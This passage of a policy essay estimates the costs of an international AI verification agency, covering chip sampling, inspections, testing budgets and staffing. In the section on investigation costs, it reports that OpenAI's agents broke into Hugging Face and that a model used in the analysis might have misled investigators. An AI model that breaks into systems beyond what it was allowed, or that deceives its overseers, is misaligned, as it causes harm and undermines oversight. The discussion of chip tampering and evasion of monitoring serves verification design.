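|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for a year (Baker) | 2.5 billion | 1 | 580,000 | 580 |
| 100,000 chips for a year (Baker) | 2.5 billion | 1 | 58,000 | 58 |
| 10,000 chips for a year | 20 million | 1 | 4,600 | 5 |
| 100,000 chips for a year | 20 million | 1 | 460 | 1, half-time |
| 10,000 chips, caught within a month | 20 million | 12 | 55,000 | 55 |
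| 1,000 chips for a year | 20 million | 1 | 46,000 | 46 |
| 1,000 chips, caught within a month | 20 million | 12 | 553,000 | 553 |
| 10²⁵ operations (Shavit) | 10 million | Rolling | 232,000 | 232 |

Sampling once a year may catch a training run only after the developer has the model. For a 90% chance of catching it in the first month, inspectors have to draw a full sample every month, as in the rows with 12 samples. A developer gains very little by training more slowly on fewer chips, because those chips then stay in the pool for longer. Shavit found that this raised the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

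### When sampling works

All of these numbers depend on a complete register of chips. If a state keeps 10,000 chips off the register, random checks of the registered ones will never find them. Because 10,000 is only 0.05% of 20 million, the register has to be extremely accurate, and outside estimates are too imprecise to reveal a gap of that size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. The agency would therefore have to build its register from serial numbers recorded at the factory.

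The owner also mustn't be able to predict or influence which chips inspectors choose. Baker suggested short-notice visits at random times, with inspectors watching the exits so that staff can't move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it. He also suggested a minimum holding period for chips in storage, because otherwise a site could always claim to have just shipped the chips that inspectors asked to see.

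A check also has to recognise a violating chip when it finds one. If inspectors recognise only a fraction *d* of them, *M*/*N* in the formula becomes *d* × *M*/*N*, so missing half of them doubles the number of checks. Shavit's calculation includes one such loss, from chips that have not yet saved a fingerprint. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a run will have saved at least one after 30 days, but only about half after a week. Quicker detection needs more frequent fingerprints, and each one briefly interrupts the chip. Tampering is a harder problem. Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's security, but that the damage would be visible on inspection. Nobody has shown that inspectors could rely on finding such damage if the owner were a government.

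Finally, Shavit had no easy way to tell AI training apart from the other work that the same chips do, so he would exempt some chips until researchers find one. If 1% of a 20-million-chip stock were exempt, that would be 200,000 chips, enough for twenty of Baker's smaller violations. I therefore read the low numbers in the table as the work needed to check a well-run register, which doesn't exist yet.

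### Smaller runs and scattered sites

As algorithms improve, *M* shrinks. Baker based his range partly on PaLM, a Google language model that took about 6,000 chips two months to train. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a year, a tenth of his smaller violation. Catching a run of that size among 20 million chips would take 46,000 checks.

If better algorithms halve the chips needed (*M*) each year while the world's stock (*N*) grows 2.5 times, *N*/*M* grows fivefold a year. The number of checks would then rise from 4,600 to 23,000 after one year, 115,000 after two and 575,000 after three. This applies to a rule that forbids a fixed level of capability. If states restrict only the largest runs of the day, *M* grows along with the industry, and Shavit expected such runs to remain detectable with few checks.

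Interrupting computing work for chip checks could cost more than employing the inspectors. To catch a 1,000-chip training run within a month, inspectors would need to examine 2.8% of all chips each year. If, as Baker assumes, every check idles 100 chips for a day, the industry would lose about 0.76% of its computing time. That would amount to $15 billion a year if AI chips produced $2 trillion of output annually.

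Spreading a run over many declared sites changes how inspectors should choose where to go, but not the number of chip checks, because the share of all chips in violation, *M*/*N*, stays the same. Suppose 20 million chips are divided equally among 1,000 sites, and 10,000 of them are in violation. If all the violating chips are at one site, inspectors who choose sites at random must visit 900 of them for a 90% chance of reaching it. If the violating chips are spread equally over 100 sites, about 22 visits give the same chance of reaching at least one of those sites. Only 100 of the 20,000 chips there are in violation, however, so inspectors need about 460 checks at that site for a 90% chance of finding one. Inspectors can avoid guessing which pattern the violator has used by drawing serial numbers at random from the whole register.

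Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government ordered it. Auditing one company would then reveal only a small part of the violation. Shavit proposed treating all owners as a single owner and sampling the world's chips together. Spreading chips across sites becomes a more serious problem if small sites don't have to register, because a developer could link many of them without any of their chips entering the sample.

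### Data centres and chip plants

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 99 large AI data centres. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and the top five together have nearly 4.9 million. A violation using 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up less than 1% of Colossus 2, so simply visiting the building would prove very little. Inspectors would need about 340 random chip checks there for a 90% chance of finding the violation.

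The total number of sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September and estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the other 56% were in equally large sites, there would be about 110 more. If those sites were a tenth as large on average, there would be about 1,100 more. A reasonable range for the total is therefore 200 to 1,200, compared with the more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations that the IAEA covers. In 2023, Baker's sources put the number of large data centres of all kinds at 100 to 1,000, and he expected far fewer to have advanced AI chips.

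Chip plants would add fewer sites to inspect. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, so the four had fewer than 80 in total, including plants that don't make AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspection of these plants as highly feasible within a year, using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. If chips are supposed to have built-in verification features, inspectors would also have to examine the designs and test a few finished chips against them.

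The IAEA carries out about 2.3 field activities per location each year. At that rate, 200 to 1,200 data centres would need roughly 460 to 2,800 visits a year, no more than the 2,900 annual inspections that Baker used as his nuclear benchmark. Monthly visits would raise the total to between 2,400 and 14,400 a year. At the IAEA's staffing ratio of 280 inspectors for about 3,000 activities, monthly visits would require about 220 to 1,300 inspectors. Data centre visits may well be shorter than nuclear ones, since a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can occupy ten inspectors for one or two weeks. The number and frequency of site visits therefore probably matter more to an inspection mandate than the few thousand chip checks.

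Existing proposals differ widely on how often inspections would take place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to nuclear arms treaties that allow a limited number of highly structured inspections, in which inspectors count specific hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. If this didn't give inspectors enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors continually verify that they stayed off.

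Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff, so keeping one inspector on duty at each of the 99 sites would take about 500 people. The draft treaty also allows other approved methods, and cameras or sensors could replace many of these people. Still, continuous verification would need a much larger organisation than random sampling.

### Searching for undeclared sites

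A limits mandate gives states and companies a reason to hide chips, because a secret data centre is the obvious place for a forbidden training run. The agency would need other ways to guard against this. It could try to stop chips from going missing, or look for the buildings where they end up.

Baker listed the ways chips could go unaccounted for. A known plant could make more than it reports, or somebody could build a secret one. Owners could also remove chips from a data centre, divert them in transit or pretend to destroy them. He proposed countering these with instruments on chip-making machines, monitoring at factory gates, records of materials purchased, cameras and random checks of serial numbers. He counted at least five layers of detection for chips at undeclared sites. A wholly secret supply chain is the least likely of these routes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements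 About AI Development* judges one very difficult to build and suggests that rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it.

Chips sold before the register starts are more worrying. In 2023 Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The problem now includes the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. If the total kept growing 2.5 times a year, these chips would make up only 16% of it after two years, but would still be enough for 2,000 of Baker's smaller violations. Tracing them would be a large one-off job in the agency's first years that the sampling formula doesn't include.

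Inspectors could find some buildings from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search through company announcements, news, social media posts, permits and satellite images. In September, less than half of the world's AI computing power was at the sites it covered, though most owners of the rest presumably weren't hiding. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, so this isn't a fair test of what a government could find, but it suggests that inspectors would have to do a lot of ordinary cataloguing before they could search for cheats.

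A small secret data centre would be much harder to detect than a large one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts, and one with 100,000 would need about 140. The sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. The 14-megawatt site would be easy to mistake for an ordinary industrial building, and newer chips would need even less power for the same work.

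The IAEA has usually relied on others to find undeclared nuclear facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states, and Baker found that it learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Those agencies pay for their own satellites and informants, so much of the cost never appears in the IAEA's budget. An AI agency could keep its running cost down in the same way, but it would then depend on a few governments to tell it where to look.

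The agency would still have to follow up the leads. Suppose analysts screen 5,000 buildings with enough electricity for a data centre, one of which hides one, and wrongly flag 2% of the others. Inspectors would have about 100 false leads and at most one real one. If each visit took ten people ten days, the search would take about 10,000 working days, compared with the roughly 14,000 days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Halving the rate of false alarms would save about 5,000 days, so better intelligence could help the agency more than hiring more inspectors.

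## What it costs to test AI models and pay the people who do it

Chip counts and data centre visits show how much computing power a developer has, but not what its models can do, so the agency would have to test models under all three mandates. Two governments already pay for this kind of work, and their budgets give a starting point for estimating the cost.

### National testing centres

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing advanced AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to expand CAISI, puts the center's current funding at about $15 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026, and the other $5 million or so is one year's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

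IFP estimates that a limited CAISI would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and help with biological weapons. A centre able to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it would need $84 million. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027, close to the estimate for the limited version.

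To reach these figures, IFP listed CAISI's tasks and estimated how many people each would take. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal operating costs. That makes about $350,000 a person. In the $84 million version, the tasks themselves cost $52 million:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor the field
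- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

Leadership, support staff, other overhead, outside contracts and computing make up the remaining $32 million. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. It sets other overhead at 10% of salaries, then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and 8% of it for computing. Working backwards from the $84 million total gives a payroll of roughly 185 people and a computing budget of about $5.7 million.

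An international agency could drop some of these tasks, such as promoting American standards abroad. But IFP expects other US departments, such as the Department of Energy, to help build the tests that require chemical, biological or nuclear expertise. An international agency would have no such departments, so it would have to hire its own experts or rely on member states to share what they know.

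IFP also assumes that most tests will last many years without major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work. That seems optimistic. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) points out that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If tests age that quickly, the $24.6 million is a permanent expense.

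Britain already spends about as much as IFP wants for CAISI. The May 2026 budget memorandum from the UK's science department, DSIT (2026), sets out £60 million of planned research and development spending for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026–27, or about $78 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is £9 million less than the year before. The department's annual report that July (DSIT 2026) put AISI's funding for the four years to 2029–30 at £240 million, an average of £60 million a year. If AISI gets the same sum every year, inflation will reduce what it can buy. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so future figures may appear in a different department's accounts.

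For this money Britain has a body that employs over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Its planned R&D spending, including computing, is less than £600,000 per technical employee. I therefore treat about $80 million as a realistic price for a capable national testing centre and a reasonable first guess for a modest testing mandate.

### The price of one investigation

Annual budgets don't show the cost of investigating a single serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, investigated how it happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 of tokens,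 the small chunks of text that developers use to measure and charge for model use.

Most of the expense came from the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read it all in six days, so they had AI agents read it for them and checked samples of the results.

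The investigators' time cost much less than the tokens. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, and assuming 220 working days, 18 days of work cost about $29,000. Even if all three had worked full time for the four weeks between the first visit and publication, their labour would have cost about $95,000, and the tokens cost at least four times that. In IFP's budget, by contrast, computing is only 8% of other costs, and its $5.7 million would pay for only 14 investigations of this size if CAISI did no other testing.

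The same comparison casts doubt on Curl's idea of charging companies about $200,000 per audit. METR's tokens alone cost twice that, and its narrow inquiry didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't run the main model involved. In a separate proposal, METR asked for outside experts to be able to run such models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That would take more computing and probably more than six days.

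OpenAI gave METR the tokens as free credits, so the $400,000 is METR's estimate of their value and may be more than they cost OpenAI to provide. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, connects these credits to a wider question about independence. That question has become more pressing since California's legislature passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

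METR reported that it took no payment, though it accepts free credits as standard policy, and that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the cases METR noted. But OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR admitted that, while drafting, it had considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. An agency with a legal right to investigate would not have this worry.

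METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Paying for the tokens wouldn't have solved this. METR would have needed either another company's model, which would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, or an openly available model running on hardware that METR controlled. An international agency may therefore need its own computers as well as its own money to be independent.

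A common fund could at least stop developers from choosing who investigates them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. The fees are voluntary, so a company could decline to join. An international agency could instead require developers to contribute credits to a shared pool. This would reduce the agency's running costs but raise developers' compliance costs by about the same amount.

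### Why testing needs more computing

Routine tests are becoming more expensive too, because AI agents can do more when they have longer to work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how models' results changed as testers raised the token limit. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could handle cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, that rose to 14 hours.

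An agency that saved money by setting a low token limit could pass a dangerous model as safe. Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

Suppose tokens cost $5 per million (a round number for illustration), and the agency gives each model 100 tasks with ten attempts at each. Testing one model would cost $12,500 if each attempt used 2.5 million tokens, $250,000 if it used 50 million, and $5 million if it used a billion. For 12 models a year, the computing bill would be $150,000, $3 million or $60 million.

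The agency wouldn't need a billion tokens for every test. On a set of healthcare questions, AISI found that extra tokens stopped helping within the usual limit. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, though it doesn't yet know how well this will work. Falling token prices may not cut the agency's costs as much as expected, because criminals will also be able to afford longer runs, and the agency will have to test what models can do in those runs.

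### The pay gap

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. The highest inspector salary is about a quarter of the lowest engineer salary in that comparison. AI inspectors could also easily find jobs in industry, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with few private employers. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits them to seven years.

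Paying 300 technical staff $130,000 each would cost the agency $39 million a year. At $500,000 each the total would be $150 million, and at $1 million it would be $300 million, about as much as all of the IAEA's verification work costs. Going from $39 million to $300 million would raise the break-even risk reduction in the first section's hypothetical case by 2.6 percentage points. The extra cost is affordable if the risk is as large as that example assumes, but the money would be hard to get from governments that have frozen the IAEA's budget.

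The agency might not have to match industry pay. If AISI paid 100 technical staff $1 million each, their salaries would exceed its planned R&D spending, so it must pay most of them far less, yet it has still managed to hire them. Some people will accept lower pay to work on safety or to see unreleased models from several companies. It is much less certain whether enough of them would move to an international agency and stay there for years. I expect the agency would pay its most experienced people more than CAISI's $195,200 but less than the top of the industry range.

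### Cheaper ways to staff the agency

Governments, universities or companies could lend experts to the agency and keep paying their salaries. If 60 of the 300 technical staff were on loan, at $500,000 each, the agency would save $30 million a year. IFP lists loans of staff from other US agencies among several temporary fixes for CAISI, but thinks these fixes would be inadequate even for the limited version. Findlay found that relying on borrowed experts had distorted the IAEA's planning.

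Secondment also creates a conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from an AI company could see a competitor's unreleased model and then return to their old job. Borrowing staff from governments instead might only replace the fear of commercial spying with the fear of government spying. The agency could restrict borrowed staff to designing tests, but it would still need its own people to examine the models.

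Automation saves labour but adds to computing costs, as the METR investigation showed. Experts also have to catch its mistakes. One of METR's AI agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it also said that it couldn't have analysed so much material in the time available without AI. Automation may therefore let a staff of 300 do far more work, but it may not let the agency cut that staff to 30.

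Hiring a mix of staff at different salaries looks more promising than paying all 300 people $500,000 each, which would cost $150 million. The agency could pay 50 leading specialists $1 million each, 100 other technical staff CAISI's $195,200, and 150 inspectors $130,000, for a total of about $89 million. Inspectors don't need to be machine-learning researchers to check serial numbers, seals and logs.

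Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder to delegate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast it with checking for a banned substance, which some inspectors can do without judging danger. With only 50 specialists, the agency could run few difficult investigations at once, and if ten left, it would lose a fifth of its best expertise. Member states would also have to accept paying some international civil servants almost eight times as much as their colleagues.

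### A yearly budget for each mandate

These pieces are enough for a rough budget. It covers a normal year and leaves out start-up costs, such as constructing offices or tracing chips sold before a register existed. The assumptions are as follows:

- Specialists earn $200,000 in the low case, close to CAISI's rate, and $500,000 in the high case. The testing mandate employs 100 or 300 of them. The other mandates add a few dozen more for hardware and intelligence work.
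- Inspectors earn $130,000. The low inspection case has 50 of them, enough for about 460 visits a year to 200 sites and an annual sample of chips. The high case has 500, for quarterly visits to 1,200 sites and monthly samples. Each inspector needs one analyst or technician on the same pay.
- To search for hidden sites, the limits mandate adds 50 or 100 inspectors and as many analysts. The high case also keeps an inspector on duty day and night at each of the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI lists, which takes 500 people.
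- Overhead is $180,000 for each specialist, inspector and analyst. Of this, $155,000 is the difference between salary and full cost in IFP's estimate, and $25,000 pays for administrators, at one for every ten staff.
- Computing for the testing mandate covers 12 models a year, with 50 million tokens per attempt in the low case and a billion in the high case, plus five investigations like METR's. Each larger mandate adds $5 million or $20 million to check developers' training records. This is a guess.
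- Secure facilities cost $5 million or $20 million for the testing mandate, and the same again for each larger mandate.
- Equipment costs $1 million or $5 million for testing, then $50,000 for each inspected site. The limits mandate adds $20 million for sensors at the 99 large sites, or about $200,000 a site. That is roughly half of what the CTBTO's preparatory commission spends per monitoring facility on everything. Satellite images and other data cost another $10 million or $50 million.
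- Travel costs $1 million or $5 million for testing and $6,000 for each site visit. That is about what the IAEA would spend per field activity if its whole travel budget went on inspections. Searches cost $6,000 for each person sent, with ten people following up each of 100 or 200 leads. Inspectors living near a site cost $20,000 each.

| Millions of dollars a year, except staff numbers | Testing, low | Testing, high | Inspection, low | Inspection, high | Limits, low | Limits, high |
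|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of specialists | 100 | 300 | 120 | 350 | 150 | 400 |
| Number of inspectors and analysts | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Specialists' pay | 20 | 150 | 24 | 175 | 30 | 200 |
| Inspectors' and analysts' pay | 0 | 0 | 13 | 130 | 26 | 221 |
| Overhead | 18 | 54 | 40 | 243 | 63 | 378 |
| Computing | 5 | 62 | 10 | 82 | 15 | 102 |
| Secure facilities | 5 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 60 |
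| Equipment | 1 | 5 | 11 | 65 | 41 | 135 |
| Travel | 1 | 5 | 4 | 34 | 10 | 56 |
| Total | 50 | 296 | 112 | 769 | 200 | 1,152 |

The budget line for secure facilities has the weakest basis, but the facilities are needed. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used METR's access to public models for three weeks in 2026. Nobody noticed because METR was used to consuming many tokens and wasn't paying for the credits. Attackers probed its systems again in May, possibly in search of frontier models. METR has since hired a head of security and is adding security staff. An agency with access to unreleased models from several companies would attract more capable thieves, including governments.

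Existing bodies provide some check on the totals. The $84 million version of CAISI and AISI's budget both fall towards the lower end of the testing range. Inspection adds $62 million in the low case and $473 million in the high case. At the IAEA's fuller average of €90,000 per field activity, the same numbers of visits would cost €41 million and €432 million. The high totals for the inspection and limits mandates exceed the $50–500 million that Curl estimated from existing bodies, but they assume that every cost is high at once.

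Under the testing mandate, specialists' pay accounts for $130 million of the $246 million difference between the low and high cases, more than any other item and more than twice as much as computing. If the agency had to pay its 300 specialists $1 million each, the high total would rise from $296 million to $446 million. At $3 million each, it would be over $1 billion.

For the larger mandates, the biggest difference is in overhead, which grows with the number of staff. Each additional inspector or analyst costs $310,000 a year, more than half of it overhead. In the high limits case, doubling specialists' pay to $1 million would add $200 million, or 17%. Replacing the round-the-clock inspectors with the sensors already in the budget would save about $165 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which remote monitoring comes first and inspectors visit the most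 important sites or follow up anything unusual.

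## Costs to developers, states and users outside the agency's budget

The most expensive agency in the budget above would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Developers, data-centre owners and states could easily spend more than that to comply with its checks, and a strict rule could cost AI users far more still. These outside costs are hard to estimate, partly because much of the equipment needed doesn't exist yet.

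### Research that has to come first

Two reports from July 2025 describe the necessary equipment in the most detail. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which kinds of agreement states could check and how. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, also compared AI and nuclear inspections in 2023.

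Research has cost little so far because little has been done. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for work on one family of secure devices, and in 2025 they expected to give another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of them for verification. Even at the top of that range, the total is about $14 million, less than CAISI spends in a year. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems on their list received little or no work. Ordinary computer security usually assumes that somebody is trustworthy, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but an international inspector has to allow for all of them working together to undermine the inspection on their government's orders.

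If states spent $100 million a year on research for three years, the cost would average $30 million a year over a ten-year agreement, which is small next to the other costs in this section. The time the research takes is probably a bigger problem than the money.

| Method | How soon states could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if they have access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
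| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | At short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Workable checks at a few key data centres | About a year, with a crash programme | Harack and colleagues |
| More robust checks covering more hardware | One to three years of intense effort | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor beside each existing AI chip | Under two years to design and test, then installation | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
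| New features inside the chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

These times assume serious political backing. The executive summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research before they can be used, and it gives no prices. Harack and colleagues say the cost of installing their network-based scheme at scale is an open question.

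### Hardware in the data centres

Security features inside an AI chip could give inspectors the clearest view of its work by keeping signed records of the programs and data it processed. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues doubt they would withstand attacks by a government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, so owners might have to replace the chip.

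Baker and colleagues illustrate what replacing existing chips could cost by multiplying 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, by $30,000, the price of an H100. The total is $120 billion, roughly 100 times the yearly budget of the most expensive agency. The world's stock is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of it, so states could avoid most of this cost by requiring better security in new chips and waiting for the old ones to wear out. Chipmakers would need several years' notice.

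A faster approach is to attach separate devices to the chips instead of modifying them. Network taps would record a sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Manufacturers could make many of these devices in older factories, whose products are easier to inspect than the most advanced chips. Precise checks might require owners to install one device per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

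The main text of the six-method study gives no prices for these devices, so the prices here are hypothetical. If a device cost $100 to make and install, fitting one to each of 20 million chips would cost $2 billion. At $1,000 per device, the total would be $20 billion, or $4 billion a year over a five-year life. With one $1,000 device for each rack of 72 chips, it would fall to about $280 million, or $56 million a year. The cost therefore depends heavily on how much error states will tolerate, because that affects whether each chip needs its own device.

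The most powerful taps would cost even more. They must capture all the traffic between chips, and the equipment that carries it is often proprietary or sits in the same package as the chip, so its makers would have to redesign it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours the simpler measure of restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which has to move far more data. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology. The owner would lose the option of switching those chips to training when it becomes more profitable.

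### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors may need to test a developer's model without seeing it, using tests that the developer mustn't see either. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both sides would build, guard and monitor together. It would work roughly as follows:

1. While the developer trains a model, its computers produce cryptographic commitments. These are short codes calculated from the data, which reveal nothing about the data but stop the developer from substituting something else later.
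2. The developer sends the real data, in encrypted form, to the neutral centre.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments, then run the inspectors' secret tests on it.
4. Both sides learn the result, and the centre deletes everything else.

States could start building such a centre now, but nobody has publicly solved all the security problems. Each side might insist on being able to wipe the computers if the other tried to seize them. States might also want several centres in different countries, so that no host could threaten to close the only one.

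The cost depends on how much work the centre has to repeat. Inspectors can check a developer's training record by re-running random parts of it and seeing whether the results match. To re-run 0.1% of the work done by the equivalent of 20 million H100s, they would need about 20,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, these would cost $600 million, or $120 million a year over five years, excluding the building, power and guards. Re-running 1% would cost ten times as much. The limits mandate's high budget has $102 million for computing and $60 million for secure facilities, so even the smaller centre would use most of that money. The centre would count as a compliance cost if states bought it separately, or as part of the agency's running cost if the agency bought it, but not both.

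### Lost computing and staff time

Developers also lose some of their computing power because their chips have to save copies of unfinished models, record their own activity and sometimes pause for a test. This is in addition to the output lost while inspectors examine chips. Harack and colleagues point out that tests during training have to be quick and automatic, because developers would repeat them many times. Sending the data elsewhere for testing would slow training further.

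Even a 1% overhead would be expensive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. At $30,000 each, those chips would have cost buyers $45–60 billion, and 1% of that is $450–600 million. This is at least four times the running cost of the cheapest inspection agency in the budget above. The full loss would be larger, because this figure covers only one company's leading chip and leaves out buildings, electricity and other suppliers' products. Each additional $100 billion a year spent on AI data centres would add $1 billion to the cost of a 1% overhead.

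If the expected loss from disaster is $10 billion a year, as in the first section's hypothetical case, an extra $500 million in costs raises the break-even risk reduction by five percentage points. Nobody has measured the overhead at the scale of a frontier training run, so the 1% figure is used only for convenience.

Interviewing staff is cheap by comparison. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. A two-hour interview with each would take about 2,500 hours, or 1.4 working years. Even if every contributor earned $1 million a year, their time would cost only $1.4 million. Preparation by lawyers might well cost more than that.

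Repairs could take much more time. AI chips often develop faults, and an inspector may need to watch each repair to make sure nobody tampers with the monitoring equipment. If 5% of chips needed repair each year, a site with 10,000 chips would have about ten repairs a week, while one with 1.5 million would have more than 200 a day. The owner could instead leave faulty chips in place and buy spares in advance. For the smaller site, 500 spare chips at $30,000 each would cost $15 million.

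### Trade secrets and state secrets

A developer's most valuable property may be a set of files that a thief could copy in full. If a model is worth $10 billion to its developer and inspections add one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft, the expected loss for that developer alone is $100 million a year, far more than the cost of escorting inspectors.

Precautions reduce this cost but create others. Both sides would want to examine the monitoring devices, since a tap could also be used for spying or sabotage. They would have to agree on simple designs, oversee the manufacturing and take apart a random sample of devices. Chip companies might have to reveal parts of their designs to foreign governments. Controlled access has some precedent, because Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code in secure rooms. Human inspectors can't erase what they have seen,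 as a computer can, so Harack and colleagues suggest that people who examine the most sensitive material might accept a ban on working for AI companies for some years. At the extreme, they might have to live and work at isolated sites for years.

The cost of exposing military secrets is harder to estimate. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security forces protected him. A government with similar fears about its military data centres may refuse to admit inspectors. The agency couldn't monitor those sites, so the refusal would lower the estimated risk reduction rather than raise the estimated compliance cost.

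### What delay costs

The cost of checking a rule can differ greatly from the cost of the rule itself. A ban on certain dangerous training data might cost users almost nothing, but inspectors would have to examine closely guarded data to enforce it. An order to switch chips off would be easier to check and reveal few secrets, but it would stop all the useful work those chips did. Harack and colleagues mention powering down or destroying chips but set the idea aside as too damaging to a country's AI industry.

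If a new model would bring its users $50 billion of benefits a year, a two-week wait for a test would cost them about $1.9 billion. A reporting requirement would cost them nothing if the developer could file the report while preparing the release, because the release would not be delayed. A one-year halt would cost users $50 billion and also delay later models. If each year's model would otherwise have added another $50 billion of yearly benefits, users would remain $50 billion a year behind until development caught up.

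Inspectors can reduce delays for developers by choosing when to check. A developer that needs a licence before training has to wait for approval, though it can use its chips for something else in the meantime. Checks after training can delay only the release, but by then the developer may already have a forbidden model.

Spending more on verification can also lower a rule's total cost. A blunt rule might restrict how owners connect their chips. Inspectors could check this without learning much about the owners' work, but the rule would hamper harmless projects too. A more precise rule could ban only certain models and leave other work unrestricted, but inspectors would need access to more sensitive information. If verifying the precise rule added $2 billion to compliance costs but reduced the cost of delays by $10 billion, the net saving would be $8 billion.

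### How much risk growth is worth

The output lost by delaying AI is hard to compare with a chance of human extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, addressed this problem in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People choose how long to use it before stopping for good.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as

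*g* > *δ* × *v*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts *v* at 6, roughly its value in the United States. The growth is then worth 10% of a year's consumption and the risk costs 6%, so people carry on until *v* reaches 10.

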